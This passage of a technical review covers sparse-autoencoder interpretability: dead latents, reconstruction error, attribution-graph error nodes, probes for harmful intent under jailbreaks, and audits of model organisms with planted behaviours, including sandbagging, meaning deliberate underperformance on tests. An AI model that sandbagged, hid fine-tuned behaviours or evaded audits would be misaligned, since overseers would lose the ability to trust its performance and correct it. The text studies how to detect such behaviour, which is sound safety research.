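Simon and colleagues could train an SAE with no dead latents for every language model in their comparison. The models were fairly small, such as GPT-2 and Pythia-410M, and the dictionaries had 8,192 latents. The result doesn't hold for very large dictionaries. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three dictionaries on activations from the middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. About 2% of the latents were dead in the dictionary with one million latents, 35% in the one with four million and 65% in the one with 34 million. Because all three used the same layer, they had the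 same γ, which therefore can't explain the increase. Training may have left the additional latents unused, or some of them may respond to things too rare for the test to detect.

### What silence in a sample can prove

Templeton and colleagues called a latent dead if it was silent on a sample of 10 million tokens. Suppose a latent fires on a share p of all tokens. The probability that it stays silent on N independent tokens is

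(1 − p)^N ≈ e^(−pN)

This equals 5% when pN is about 3. If a latent never fires on N tokens, we can therefore conclude with 95% confidence only that its firing rate is below 3/N. Statisticians call this the rule of three, which *Missing data as data* credits to Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

| Dictionaries | Sample on which dead latents were silent | Highest rate that silence allows |
|---|---|---|
| Bricken and colleagues | 100 million | 1 in 33 million |
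| Templeton and colleagues | 10 million | 1 in 3.3 million |
| Simon and colleagues | 100,000 | 1 in 33,000 |

A latent that responds to something found once in a billion tokens has a 99% chance of not firing in a sample of 10 million tokens. Researchers would need about three billion tokens to have a 95% chance of seeing it fire.

The smallest sample in the table is large enough for the dictionaries it was used for. With 64 of 8,192 latents active at a time, the average latent fires on 0.8% of inputs, and the number of dead latents levelled off by about 100,000 inputs. The same sample would be too small for sparser dictionaries. In a dictionary from Bricken and colleagues, the mostly interpretable latents clustered around a firing rate of one in 100,000. A latent with that rate has a 37% chance of never firing on 100,000 inputs.

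The rule also assumes that the tokens are independent, but tokens from the same text are not. Ten million tokens may come from only 10,000 texts of 1,000 tokens each. For a latent that responds to a topic, N is then closer to 10,000 than to 10 million. The kind of text matters too, since a sample of English news can't be used to test latents for computer code. Medical researchers face the same difficulty when a trial records no side effects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends the rule of three for such trials, but also advises asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for side effects.

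Enlarging the sample can help separate unusable latents from rare ones. In the formula for death by ReLU, going from 100,000 to a million inputs raises C only from 4.26 to 4.75, so at a γ of 15 the predicted share of dead latents falls only from 39% to 38%. More of the latents for rare concepts, however, should fire as the sample grows. If the number of dead latents levels off, that suggests most of the remaining ones are unusable, though some may respond to inputs too rare to appear even in the largest sample.

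A latent that fires occasionally may still have no meaning. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) trained SAEs on artificial data and found that, even with an auxiliary loss, some latents counted as dead fired occasionally. The paper takes this as a sign that training had settled on a poor solution.

### The ultra-rare latents of 2023

Bricken and colleagues found that 168 of the 4,096 latents in their dictionary never fired on 100 million examples and another 292 fired on fewer than one in a million. They excluded both groups, 11% of the dictionary, from further analysis. Almost all of the more frequent latents were interpretable, but almost none of the ultra-rare ones were, and longer training caused more of the ultra-rare ones to stop firing. The team concluded that the ultra-rare latents were probably an artifact of SAE training.

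Neel Nanda observed that these latents nearly all shared one encoder direction, which reappeared across seeds. This seemed to suggest the opposite. In February 2024, Anthropic proposed an explanation for both findings. The shared direction consists of model neurons that are weakly active over the whole dataset. After the SAE subtracts its bias, the encoder receives a consistent non-zero value for each of these neurons, so a weight of the opposite sign lowers the pre-activation on every input, just as a negative bias would. If a latent never develops a useful decoder direction, each activation makes the loss worse, so training makes it fire less, and putting weight on these neurons is one way to do that.

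On this account, the L1 penalty was killing latents before they learned to represent anything useful. The decoder directions were indistinguishable from random, which fits this explanation. The shared encoder direction could recur across seeds because every run used activations from the same model, even though the latents represented nothing. Recurrence is therefore weaker evidence of meaning than it first appears. Anthropic presented the explanation as preliminary, but it supports the decision to exclude these latents.

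A cutoff based only on firing frequency is harder to defend. Bricken and colleagues found that in dictionaries with many latents and a strong penalty, the firing rates of ultra-rare and interpretable latents often overlapped. They could still separate the two groups by also using each latent's bias and the dot product of its encoder and decoder directions.

### Finding latents for rare concepts

Templeton and colleagues studied how common a concept has to be before it gets its own latent, using the names of chemical elements, cities, animals and foods. A concept had a 50% chance of getting one when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of live latents. The largest dictionary had about 12 million live latents, so its threshold was roughly one in 12 million tokens. For a concept that appears once in a billion tokens to have the same chance, the dictionary would need about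 a billion live latents. A dictionary that has no latent for a specific concept may still express it by combining several broader ones.

Dead latents therefore limit which concepts a dictionary can show. If all 34 million latents had been alive, the same relation would put the threshold near one in 34 million. Some latents counted as dead may have been alive, because a latent that fires once in 12 million tokens has a 43% chance of not firing on the test's 10 million tokens. But most latents also fire on related words, which makes them easier to detect, so such misses probably explain only part of the 65%.

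*Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) proposes training a specialized SAE on text from one subject area instead of building ever larger dictionaries. Suppose a concept appears once in a billion tokens overall, but only within a field that makes up one ten-thousandth of all text. Within that field, it appears once in 100,000 tokens, which is common enough for an ordinary dictionary to capture. However, researchers have to know which field to search.

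### Silent neurons in the model itself

Language models also contain neurons that never seem to fire. In *Neurons in Large Language Models*, Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023) examined the feed-forward neurons of OPT, a family of Meta models with up to 66 billion parameters. They ran more than 20 million tokens of encyclopedia articles, code, legal texts, forum posts and other material through the models. In some layers of the largest model, over 70% of the neurons never fired. The silent neurons were all in the first half of the network.

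OPT uses ReLU, so a silent neuron outputs exactly zero, and removing it causes no error on the sampled texts because it adds nothing to the residual stream. Removing it could still cause errors on other texts, since by the rule of three it might fire as often as once in 6.7 million tokens. Voita and colleagues acknowledged that some of these neurons might respond to patterns too rare to appear in their data.

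This is plausible because many of the neurons that did fire in those layers were very specific. The largest model had 5,351 neurons that each responded to at most five tokens, usually variants of one word, such as "weather" and "Weather". Other neurons fired only at the first few positions of a text, whatever it was about. For many neurons, the beginning-of-sequence token caused most activations, so leaving it out could make some working neurons look dead.

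The definition fits newer models poorly. *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026) notes that SwiGLU, the feed-forward design of the Llama and Qwen families, has become common. Each SwiGLU neuron multiplies the output of a SiLU gate by a second factor. SiLU(g) is exactly zero only at g = 0. At g = −1 it is −0.27, and if the second factor is 3, the neuron's value is −0.81. Almost every neuron therefore has a non-zero value at almost every token, and a count of exact zeros would find hardly any dead ones. Treating all negative values as inactive would also be wrong. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025) notes that strong activations can have either sign, so the same neuron can add its output direction to the residual stream or subtract it. The paper also reports neurons for which the small negative values of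 the gate clearly matter.

*Exploring the Limits of Pruning* (2026) instead averages the absolute value of each neuron's activation over the tokens of a prompt. This counts negative activations as well as positive ones, but it can hide rare activity. A neuron that has a value of 10 on one token in 10,000 and zero on the rest averages 0.001, the same as a neuron that is always at 0.001. Recording the largest absolute value as well would distinguish the two.

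In *Aurora*, Dewulf, Pai and colleagues (2026) define a dead neuron as one that persistently receives both a weak gradient and small updates during training. They studied models trained with Muon, an optimizer that adjusts each weight matrix as a whole. Muon can give some neurons much smaller updates than others, and the imbalance reinforces itself until those neurons contribute almost nothing. The team found strong evidence of such neurons in released models, especially in the early layers. Their optimizer, which evens out the updates, prevented neuron death in all their experiments and produced models with a lower loss.

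Neurons that never fire may be wasted capacity, like unusable latents, rather than detectors for rare words. Both explanations predict silent neurons in the early layers, so a neuron's location doesn't show which one applies. The training history can help distinguish them, but researchers who study a released model usually don't have it.

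## What the dictionary fails to reconstruct

Researchers decide to drop the first token or to penalize dense latents. Nobody decides to drop the reconstruction error, but every analysis of latents leaves it out. If a sparse autoencoder (SAE) turns an activation x into a reconstruction x̂, then

x = x̂ + e

The latents describe only the reconstruction x̂, so labelling, ranking or ablating them reveals nothing about the error e. Researchers often call e "dark matter". It could contain noise, features the dictionary never learned, or mistakes the SAE introduces.

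Some features are certainly missing. Claude 3 Sonnet can list all the London boroughs, but its 34-million-latent dictionary had latents for only about 60% of them, as *Resurrecting the Salmon* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby, 2025) recounts.

### The predictable part of the error

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, tested how much of the error a linear function of the activation can predict. They collected about 247,000 activations each from Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models, ran them through published dictionaries and split each error vector in two:

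e = Bx + r

Bx is the linear part of the error, where the matrix B and a constant are fitted to best predict the error from x. The remainder r is the part of the error that this fit can't predict. On activations held out from the fit, the linear part explained 15% to 72% of the variance in the error, depending on the dictionary. A separate linear fit explained 70% to 95% of the variance in the error's squared length.

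A missing latent would leave an error that is a linear function of the activation. Suppose an activation is 3a + 2b, where a and b are perpendicular directions of length one, and the dictionary has a latent for a but none for b. The error is 2b, which is exactly the activation multiplied by the matrix bbᵀ. A threshold leaves a nonlinear error. If a JumpReLU latent has a threshold of 1, it reconstructs the values 0, 0.8 and 1.2 as 0, 0 and 1.2. The errors are 0, 0.8 and 0, which do not lie on a straight line when plotted against the original values.

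The two parts behaved differently as dictionaries grew. In the middle layers of Gemma 2, larger dictionaries with the same number of active latents per token had a smaller linear part, but the remainder stayed about the same size. This is what one would expect if growth adds missing features and the remainder has another cause. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, gives the formula that Engels and colleagues fitted to layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, where w is the number of latents:

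FVU = 0.186 + 2.708 · w^(−0.317)

By this formula, going from 16,000 latents to a million would reduce the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) from 0.31 to 0.22, and no dictionary of this kind would get below 0.186. The survey points out that 0.186 is an extrapolation beyond the sizes tested, not a proven limit. Larger dictionaries also had their largest errors on mostly the same tokens as smaller ones.

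Engels and colleagues then tested whether a better encoder would help. They kept the dictionary and the number of active latents the same, but used a search algorithm to choose the latents for each activation. The total error fell by 3% to 5% and the remainder hardly changed, so a poor choice of latents is not the main cause of the remainder. The limit on the number of active latents may contribute, since the remainder shrank in dictionaries that used more latents per token.

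### Whether the remainder is noise

Engels and colleagues replaced a language model's activations with the reconstruction plus either the linear part of the error or the remainder. Each part recovered roughly as much of the lost performance as its size predicted, with the linear part perhaps doing slightly better. The model therefore uses both parts, since restoring noise should not improve its performance.

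The remainder is harder to interpret, though. A new SAE trained on the remainder of one dictionary's error left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for one trained on the linear part. Its latents also scored about five percentage points lower on automated interpretability. These small differences are weak evidence that the two parts differ in kind.

The paper's summary that about half of the error vector is linearly predictable also needs qualification, because the reported R² is an average over coordinates, as the survey notes. A coordinate with a tiny error counts as much as one with a huge error. If B predicts 10% of the error in a coordinate with variance 100 and 90% of the error in a coordinate with variance 1, the average is 50%, but B predicts only 11% of the total variance. In models with outlier dimensions, the average could differ considerably from the share of total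 variance predicted. The study also excluded the first 200 tokens of every text, because dictionaries reconstruct early tokens more easily, so it doesn't cover errors at the attention sink.

Later work supports the idea that the linearly predictable part of the error consists largely of unlearned features. O'Neill and colleagues trained SAEs on about 50 million tokens of medical text instead of general text. Their SAEs explained 15% to 20% more of the variance than Gemma Scope dictionaries did, and their error was less linearly predictable. They also describe the part that neither the SAE nor the linear prediction explains as smaller, but they report a higher value for its share of the activation's variance. Taken literally, that value means this part grew while the total error shrank.

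A small reconstruction error doesn't guarantee that the latents are right. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes SAEs trained on artificial data with 3,200 known features. In the simplest setting, one common type of SAE explained about 67% of the variance but recovered only three of the features, while a TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them. In a harder setting, the best result was 43%. The SAEs favoured the most frequent features.

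A component's share of the variance also doesn't show how much it matters for a particular behaviour. The survey describes an experiment by Gurnee and colleagues that split a model's representation of a concept into two components, one of which held 6% to 7% of the variance. Swapping in the smaller component from another concept put that concept among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, while swapping in the larger one did so in 5%. The experiment did not involve reconstruction errors, but it shows why an analyst can't tell from an FVU of 0.2 whether the missing fifth of the variance matters.

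### Error nodes in attribution graphs

An attribution graph is a diagram of how a model arrived at one output on one prompt. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) build these graphs with a cross-layer transcoder, which predicts the outputs of the MLP blocks. They replaced the MLP blocks of an 18-layer model with a transcoder of 10 million units and tested it on prompts that the original model completed correctly but without high confidence. The most likely next token stayed the same on only half of these prompts.

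To explain the original model rather than this imperfect copy, they make three changes for each prompt:

1. They add the transcoder's error back at every layer and token. Each of these errors becomes an error node in the graph.
2. They freeze the attention patterns, so every head keeps the weights it had in the original run.
3. They freeze the factors by which normalization divides each vector.

The resulting model gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt. It is also linear between units, so the input to unit t, before its threshold, is a sum over earlier nodes s:

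h_t = Σ_s a_s · w_(s→t)

Here a_s is the activation of node s, and w_(s→t) is the strength of its connection to t. An error node contributes a fixed vector in the same way, but it has no incoming connections, so an analyst tracing a path backwards has to stop there.

The exact match is not evidence that the graph explains the output, because the error nodes add back whatever the transcoder missed. In an earlier example described in the survey, Marks and colleagues included SAE errors as nodes in circuits for grammatical agreement. Removing the error nodes in the residual stream severely disrupted the model.

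Ameisen and colleagues measure the share of the error nodes with an influence matrix. They take the absolute strengths of all connections, scale them so that each node's inputs sum to one, and call the result A. The total influence along paths of every length is

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix. The replacement score is the share of the influence from input tokens to output that passes only through transcoder units. The completeness score is more lenient, because it gives credit for each node whose direct inputs come mostly from units, even if the path later reaches an error.

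| Transcoder for the 18-layer model | Completeness | Replacement | Average path length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer | 0.80 | 0.61 | 2.3 |
| Separate for each layer | 0.78 | 0.37 | 3.7 |

Even with the better tool, 39% of the influence involves error nodes. The survey suggests that shorter paths have fewer chances to meet an error, and a rough calculation supports this. If errors supply 20% of every node's input, a path of 2.3 steps avoids them with a probability of 0.8^2.3, or 0.60. If they supply 22% and the path has 3.7 steps, the probability is 0.78^3.7, or 0.40. Both are close to the measured scores.

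Complete graphs are too large to read, so the team also prunes them. By default, they keep the most influential nodes that together account for about 80% of the influence on the output, then the connections that account for about 98% of the remaining influence. Pruning typically leaves 10% of the nodes and 0.2% of the connections. The team chose the thresholds by hand and calls them arbitrary. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) first limits the graph to the 7,500 most influential units, then uses the same two thresholds.

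Ameisen and colleagues show what is lost at different node thresholds for one prompt, in which the model completes an acronym. In this analysis, they count pruned nodes as errors.

| Influence kept when pruning nodes | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

Pruned nodes are easier to recover than the contents of error nodes, because rebuilding the graph with a higher threshold restores pruned nodes, while error nodes require a better transcoder.

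Freezing attention hides a different part of the computation. When Claude 3.5 Haiku answered a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traced the answer "B" to the letter B in the question. It didn't show how the model identified option B as correct, because that information affected which tokens the attention heads attended to. For the same reason, a graph can't show an attention sink switching a head off. Freezing normalization also hides the main way some dense latents in Gemma 2 2B regulate the model's confidence.

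Error nodes can still serve as a warning. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) includes their total and average influence among the inputs to a classifier that detects faulty reasoning steps. An analyst can also report the error nodes' share of influence for each prompt to show how far to trust that prompt's graph.

### A refusal that the graph could not explain

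Error nodes can dominate a graph when the prompt is unusual. Ameisen and colleagues describe a malware request, written with scrambled capital letters and misspellings, that Claude 3.5 Haiku refused. Almost all nodes at the scrambled words were error nodes, so the team could not trace where the refusal came from. They note that the transcoder probably predicts the model poorly on text so unlike its training data.

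Anthropic described a second case in April 2025. Brian Chen and Jack Lindsey gave the same model a prompt that spelled out "bomb" with spaces between the letters and asked how to make one. The model refused. Chen and Lindsey had expected this failed jailbreak to be a useful baseline for a similar one that had partly worked. At first the graph seemed to explain the refusal. Units for the letters activated units for bombs, which activated units for harmful requests, which led the model to refuse.

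However, the graph contained no units specific to making a bomb, although such units had been central to the model's refusal of a direct request. The remaining candidate was a unit for bombs in general that promoted several of the "harmful request" units. But that unit was even more active on a harmless question about how to detect a bomb, which the model answered, so the unit alone could not explain the refusal. When Chen and Lindsey set it aside and traced back from the earliest "harmful request" units, they found mostly error nodes.

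The graph did lead to a discovery. The word "make" had little influence in it, so changing "make" to "detect" should not affect the answer. The model indeed refused the harmless version, opening with the same words it had used for the harmful one. It also refused a plain question about detecting a bomb when "bomb" was spelled out, but answered when the letters were hidden as the initials of four words.

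Chen and Lindsey speculate that spelled-out words resemble jailbreaks the model learned to refuse in training. They found no direct evidence for this, such as a unit for obscured text that feeds the "harmful request" units. Such a signal could be in the error nodes, but the graph can't confirm it. The frozen attention patterns could also hide part of the cause. A graph can therefore correctly rule out one explanation without identifying the actual cause.

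### Probes for harmful intent

Error nodes show that something is missing from one prompt's explanation, while a probe can test whether a particular kind of information is missing across thousands of prompts. In the March 2025 post that introduced the frequency penalty for dense latents, Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported such a test, in which they trained probes on layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B to detect whether a user intends harm. A harmful request kept its label even when a jailbreak got the model to comply.

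The training data combined harmful requests from HarmBench with harmless instructions from Alpaca, both public datasets. The team added four jailbreaks, such as role-play instructions, to harmful prompts. They also created harmless prompts that looked harmful, such as ones that asked only how many words a harmful request contained. There were 4,046 training examples and 1,014 validation examples.

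A further 3,850 examples from different sources tested whether the probes generalized. The sources were AdvBench (harmful requests), a benchmark of prompts that models often refuse by mistake, and an internal chat dataset. The examples included two jailbreaks that had not appeared in training and new ways of making a request harmless, such as asking for synonyms of its key words.

The team evaluated each probe by AUROC, the probability that it scores a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. A linear probe on the raw activations reached 1.0 on the training and validation data and at least 0.999 on the new data. The same kind of probe trained on the SAE's reconstructions had a lower AUROC, and the table shows the differences.

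| Dictionary | Training data | Test data of the same kind | New datasets and jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope | 0.0009 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| Gemma Scope, fine-tuned on chats | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

A loss of 0.048 means the probe ranks about one pair in 20 wrongly, instead of at most one in 1,000. Fine-tuning the dictionary on conversations removed only about a fifth of this loss.

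Smith and colleagues conclude that the SAE discards relevant information. The nearly perfect scores on familiar data show that the reconstruction keeps enough information to separate those prompts. It may lose the part of the signal that stays reliable when the wording changes. Or the SAE may reconstruct unfamiliar jailbreaks less accurately, much as the transcoder probably failed on the scrambled malware request. Or the information may still be in the reconstruction, but the probe learned a different direction from its training data. Training a probe on reconstructions of the new data would help separate these explanations. If it also reached 0.999, the SAE would not have lost the information.

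Probes on individual latents did worse than the linear probe. A single latent could not fit even the training data. A probe on about 20 latents fitted the familiar data but generalized noticeably worse. The team had expected it to generalize better, because a probe limited to a few meaningful concepts should have less opportunity to learn accidental patterns.

The latents did help the team discover that only the harmless examples contained questions, so a probe could have succeeded by detecting question marks. The team removed this and similar clues before the comparison. Removing them probably helped the linear probe too, so the comparison slightly understates what the SAE contributed.

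### A limit of dictionaries or of interpretability

The probing experiments, together with similar negative results from other groups, led Smith and colleagues to make SAE research a lower priority. Sam Marks, who had worked on the earlier circuits with error nodes, objected to their reading of the experiments in a comment on the post. Marks argued that even with a perfect dictionary, probes on a few latents might not generalize better than ordinary probes. On this view, the experiment tested whether a classifier works better when it depends on a few understandable concepts, and if it doesn't, that is a limit of interpretability in general rather than of SAEs. Marks thought a fairer test would be to have people inspect the latents and decide which ones the probe may use.

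One of the post's authors replied that the change of priorities was based on many results, including failures at other tasks and known defects of SAEs. The author added that a large gap still counts against SAEs, whether it arises because the dictionary learned the wrong concepts or because harmful intent isn't a single concept in the model.

Marks's objection is convincing for the probes that use only a few latents. Harmful intent may depend on many weak clues, in which case any method limited to 20 concepts will lose some of them, however good the dictionary is. The post lists this among its explanations.

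The objection doesn't apply to the probe on the full reconstruction. That probe could use every latent, and nobody had to understand any of them. With a perfect dictionary, x̂ would equal x and the gap would be zero. The loss of 0.048 is therefore a defect of these particular dictionaries, although it was measured on only one model, one layer and one task.

Marks also argued that interpretability is most valuable where no labelled data can isolate the behaviour of interest, such as when distinguishing a model that gives the answer it believes from one that gives the answer the user wants to hear. Detecting harmful intent is not such a case, because labelled examples are plentiful and a linear probe takes little compute. But researchers also needed those labels to measure what the reconstruction lost, which they did by training a probe on the raw activations.

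## Whether the exclusions have hidden safety-relevant computation

Probes for harmful intent generalized worse on a dictionary's reconstructions than on the raw activations, so a routine exclusion can affect information that matters for safety. This result doesn't show that the exclusion has hidden a dangerous behaviour from anyone. An experiment would have to show that a default filter removes a signal, that the signal carries information about a harmful or concealed behaviour, and that an auditor misses the behaviour with the filter but finds it without the filter. Each of the closest studies fails to establish at least one of these points, usually the last.

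With the harmful-intent probes, an auditor can avoid the loss by using the raw activations. The model refused the request in the failed jailbreak, so there was no harmful behaviour to miss. A frequency penalty could remove latents that regulate a model's confidence, but confidence isn't harmful in itself. A dictionary could also lack a latent for a rare trigger, or researchers could mistake one for a dead latent, but the evidence on dead latents doesn't include such a case.

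Researchers can tell what an audit missed only if they already know the model's hidden behaviour. They therefore deliberately train models, called model organisms, to have an unusual behaviour, and test whether an auditor can find it.

### Traces of fine-tuning at the first tokens

Many analyses drop the first token of a text, and some drop more. Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025) found in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* that these positions can reveal what a model learned in fine-tuning. They studied 33 model organisms, fine-tuned from seven models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents, such as bad advice on baking cakes. Six had been trained on harmful medical, financial or sports advice, which can make a model misbehave in other areas too. Six hid a secret word in a game, and one had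 picked up a preference for cats from lists of numbers.

The team ran each fine-tuned model and its original version on 10,000 unrelated texts. They took the activations at the middle layer for the first five positions, including the beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token, and averaged the difference at each position j:

δ_j = average over texts of (h_j^fine-tuned − h_j^original)

They then translated δ_j into words with the logit lens and with Patchscope, which inserts the difference into a short prompt and records which words the model predicts next. Depending on the model, 20% to 80% of the top 20 Patchscope words at the best position were related to the fine-tuning data. They also added a multiple of δ_j to the model's activations while it answered unrelated prompts. When they did this to a model trained on false baking facts and asked it for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist,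 it wrote about a method for baking cakes.

A language model acting as an auditor received these results and had to work out what the fine-tuning was for. In some runs it could also send prompts to both versions of the model. A second language model graded the answer from 1 to 5. A grade of 2 roughly meant the auditor had identified the broad objective, and higher grades required specific details.

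| What the auditor had | Models with a grade of at least 2 | Models with a grade of at least 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Activation differences, no prompts | 82% | 24% |
| Activation differences, 5 prompts | 91% | 30% |
| No activation differences, 50 prompts | 39% | 1% |

The early tokens carry information about planted behaviours, some of which are harmful. For three of the six models trained on harmful advice, the auditor reliably noticed the bad data or the abnormal behaviour from the differences alone.

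However, an auditor who left out the first token, or even the first five, could probably still find many of the traces, so the experiment doesn't show that dropping these tokens would hide the behaviours. The team also examined positions up to the 128th, and later positions generally carried less information. When the auditor received results from only one of these later positions, its grades varied more but still contained the signal.

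Minder, Slocum and colleagues exclude early tokens from one step of their method. To decide how strongly to add δ_j, they measure the average length of the model's activation vectors. They ignore the first three tokens, whose activations are often unnaturally long, probably because of attention sinks. In a 100-token text with 99 vectors of length 20 and one of length 1,000, the average would be 29.8 instead of 20. It makes sense to leave early tokens out of this average but still use them to study the fine-tuning, since they are a good source of information about it.

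### How realistic the traces are

The team suspects that the traces are a form of overfitting. If every training text is about cakes, a model can lower its loss by shifting its activations towards cakes all the time, whatever the input. To test this, they replaced the part of the fine-tuned activation that lies along δ_j with the original model's value:

h_new = P h_original + (I − P) h_fine-tuned

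P is the projection onto the direction of δ_j, and I is the identity matrix. This intervention raised the loss on the fine-tuning data in all three models tested. It lowered the loss on unrelated text in two of them, as expected if the shift is overfitting. The result on unrelated text was unclear for the third, Gemma 3 1B, because replacing its activations along other directions did similar damage.

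Adding unrelated text to the training data weakened the traces. Even one unrelated text for every ten about the planted behaviour weakened them substantially. With equal amounts, the auditor's average grade no longer exceeded 2 in any setting, although some models also learned the false facts less well. The team found little or no trace of ordinary chat-tuning, which uses varied data. They conclude that the effect seems specific to narrow fine-tuning and warn against treating narrowly fine-tuned models as realistic stand-ins for models with broader training.

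Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, found that mixing unrelated data into training doesn't reliably hide a behaviour. They trained the same behaviour into small models by several methods and adjusted the training so that the models showed it about equally often. They then audited the models with activation oracles, which are language models trained to describe another model's activations in words. Across eight comparisons with equal amounts of relevant and unrelated data, mixing substantially lowered the auditor's accuracy in two, raised it in two and made little difference in four.

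Szablewski and colleagues did not directly replicate the earlier result, because they applied their version of the logit lens to the last three positions of the prompt and the first 32 of the response, rather than to the first five tokens of unrelated texts. But their results show that how easily an auditor finds a behaviour depends on how the model learned it. A filter that proves harmless on one model organism could therefore still hide the same behaviour in another.

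### When an artifact looks like a new behaviour

Researchers can also make the opposite mistake of keeping an artifact and treating it as a change in the model. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) documents this in crosscoders. A crosscoder is a sparse dictionary trained on two models at once, here the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. Each latent has one activation f but two decoder directions, d_base and d_chat. If d_base is nearly zero, the latent appears to represent something that only the chat model has. Such latents are an obvious place to look for behaviours that fine-tuning introduced, including deceptive ones.

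The original crosscoder uses an L1 penalty. For each latent, it is

f · (‖d_base‖ + ‖d_chat‖)

This penalty can make a shared concept look specific to the chat model in two ways. One is shrinkage. Suppose a latent has an activation of 1, and the base model contains an amount c of the concept. If b is the length of d_base, training minimizes

(c − b)² + λb

If a concept has strength c in a model, the best length for its direction in that model is b = c − λ/2, or zero if c is smaller than λ/2. With λ = 0.4, a concept with strength 1 in the chat model and 0.15 in the base model gets a direction of length 0.8 in the chat model and zero in the base model. The latent then looks exclusive to the chat model, and the base model's 0.15 ends up in the reconstruction error.

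The other way is decoupling, in which the dictionary describes one concept with separate latents for the two models. Suppose both models represent a concept equally strongly, with an activation of 1 and directions of length 1. A single shared latent has a penalty of 1 × (1 + 1) = 2. A chat-only latent and a base-only latent that always fire together have penalties of 1 each, which also total 2. The L1 penalty therefore doesn't favor the shared latent, and if the crosscoder learns the separate pair, the concept looks specific to the chat model even though both models represent it.

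To detect both problems, Minder and colleagues looked for the best multiple of a latent's chat direction to explain the base model's activations:

β_base = the β that minimizes Σ ‖β · f · d_chat − h_base‖²

β_chat comes from the same calculation on the chat model's activations. The ratio β_base/β_chat is near 0 for a latent specific to the chat model and near 1 for one equally present in both models. Calculating the ratio on the reconstruction errors instead of the full activations reveals shrinkage, and calculating it on the reconstructions reveals decoupling.

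The L1 crosscoder had 3,176 latents that looked exclusive to the chat model. Most failed the test, which required a ratio below 0.2 on the errors and below 0.5 on the reconstructions. The team then trained a crosscoder with BatchTopK, which keeps a fixed number of the largest activations across a batch of texts. BatchTopK doesn't penalize the length of a direction, and a pair of decoupled latents uses two of the kept activations instead of one. Most of the chat-only latents in this second crosscoder passed the test.

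An intervention supported the result. The team added latents' chat contributions to the base model's activations, ran the rest of the chat model on them, and measured how far the predictions still differed from the real chat model's. They tested the half of the latents that looked most chat-specific by direction length separately from the other half. Near the start of a response, the more chat-specific half of the BatchTopK latents closed 50% of the gap, while the other half closed 6%. In the L1 crosscoder, the latents that looked most chat-specific did no better than the others, and sometimes did worse.

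In this case, discarding latents makes an audit more accurate. An auditor who accepted every chat-only latent from the L1 crosscoder would report many changes that fine-tuning had not made. The experiment doesn't include a false alarm about a dangerous behaviour, though, because the chat model was ordinary. Several of the genuine chat-only latents were related to safety, such as one for requests for harmful instructions and one for prejudiced remarks.

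A second possible false alarm comes from *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), in which auditors looked for models that sandbagged, or deliberately underperformed on tests. The auditors did not use sparse autoencoders (SAEs), because training them for each model would have taken too long. When researchers applied SAEs to two of the models, they found active latents related to programming errors, hedging and refusal. One latent they examined, number 17006, tracked the amount of sandbagging only weakly. The researchers noted that the auditors might have taken such a finding as evidence of sandbagging, and remained divided on whether SAEs would have helped.

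### What the crosscoder leaves out

Even the better crosscoder misses much of what chat-tuning changed. Over full responses, giving the base model the chat model's reconstruction closed 59% of the gap between their predictions. Giving it the reconstruction error instead closed slightly more. Near the start of a response, the reconstruction closed 78% and the error did much worse. An analysis based only on latents would therefore describe how the chat model begins a response better than how it continues.

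Excluding signals tied to chat formatting could also hide safety-relevant computation. About 40% of the BatchTopK crosscoder's chat-only latents fire mainly on template tokens, the markers that separate the user's messages from the model's. When Minder and colleagues gave the base model the chat model's activations at these tokens alone, the gap between the two models closed as much as it did with the more chat-specific half of the latents, or slightly more. They also cite Leong and colleagues, who found that a model's ability to refuse depends on information gathered at template tokens.

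Template tokens are the same in every conversation, so they seem natural to filter out. Szablewski and colleagues removed them in one part of their study, where they compared a model's activations with and without an instruction to show the planted behaviour. They also removed the instruction's tokens, keeping only the text that both versions shared. Removing the instruction makes sense, because it has no counterpart in the other version and would reveal the planted behaviour. Removing the chat formatting could lose information about how the model prepares its response. But none of these studies ran an audit both with and without template tokens, so there is no evidence yet that excluding them has hidden a harmful behaviour.

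### Filters in actual audits

Szablewski and colleagues also describe in detail how they tried to find planted behaviours with an SAE. The behaviours in this test were harmless: a preference for Italian food and a habit of mentioning submarines in military contexts. They used 12 versions of Gemma 3 1B and a Gemma Scope 2 dictionary with 16,384 latents. The main version of the test had four steps:

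1. Run the fine-tuned model and the original on 50 general-knowledge prompts, and record each latent's highest activation in each prompt.
2. Rank the latents by how much fine-tuning had increased their activation, and keep at most the top 150.
3. Look up the published label of each remaining latent, and leave out those that have none.
4. Have a language model judge which labels relate to the planted behaviour, and calculate their share among the active latents.

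Some labels match by chance. To estimate how often, the team applied the judge for one behaviour to models trained on the other and used these scores to set a noise floor. Only one of the 12 models scored above its floor, at 0.062 against 0.057. The best Italian-food model scored 0.070, below its floor of 0.075. The team left SAEs out of their main results because so little usable signal remained.

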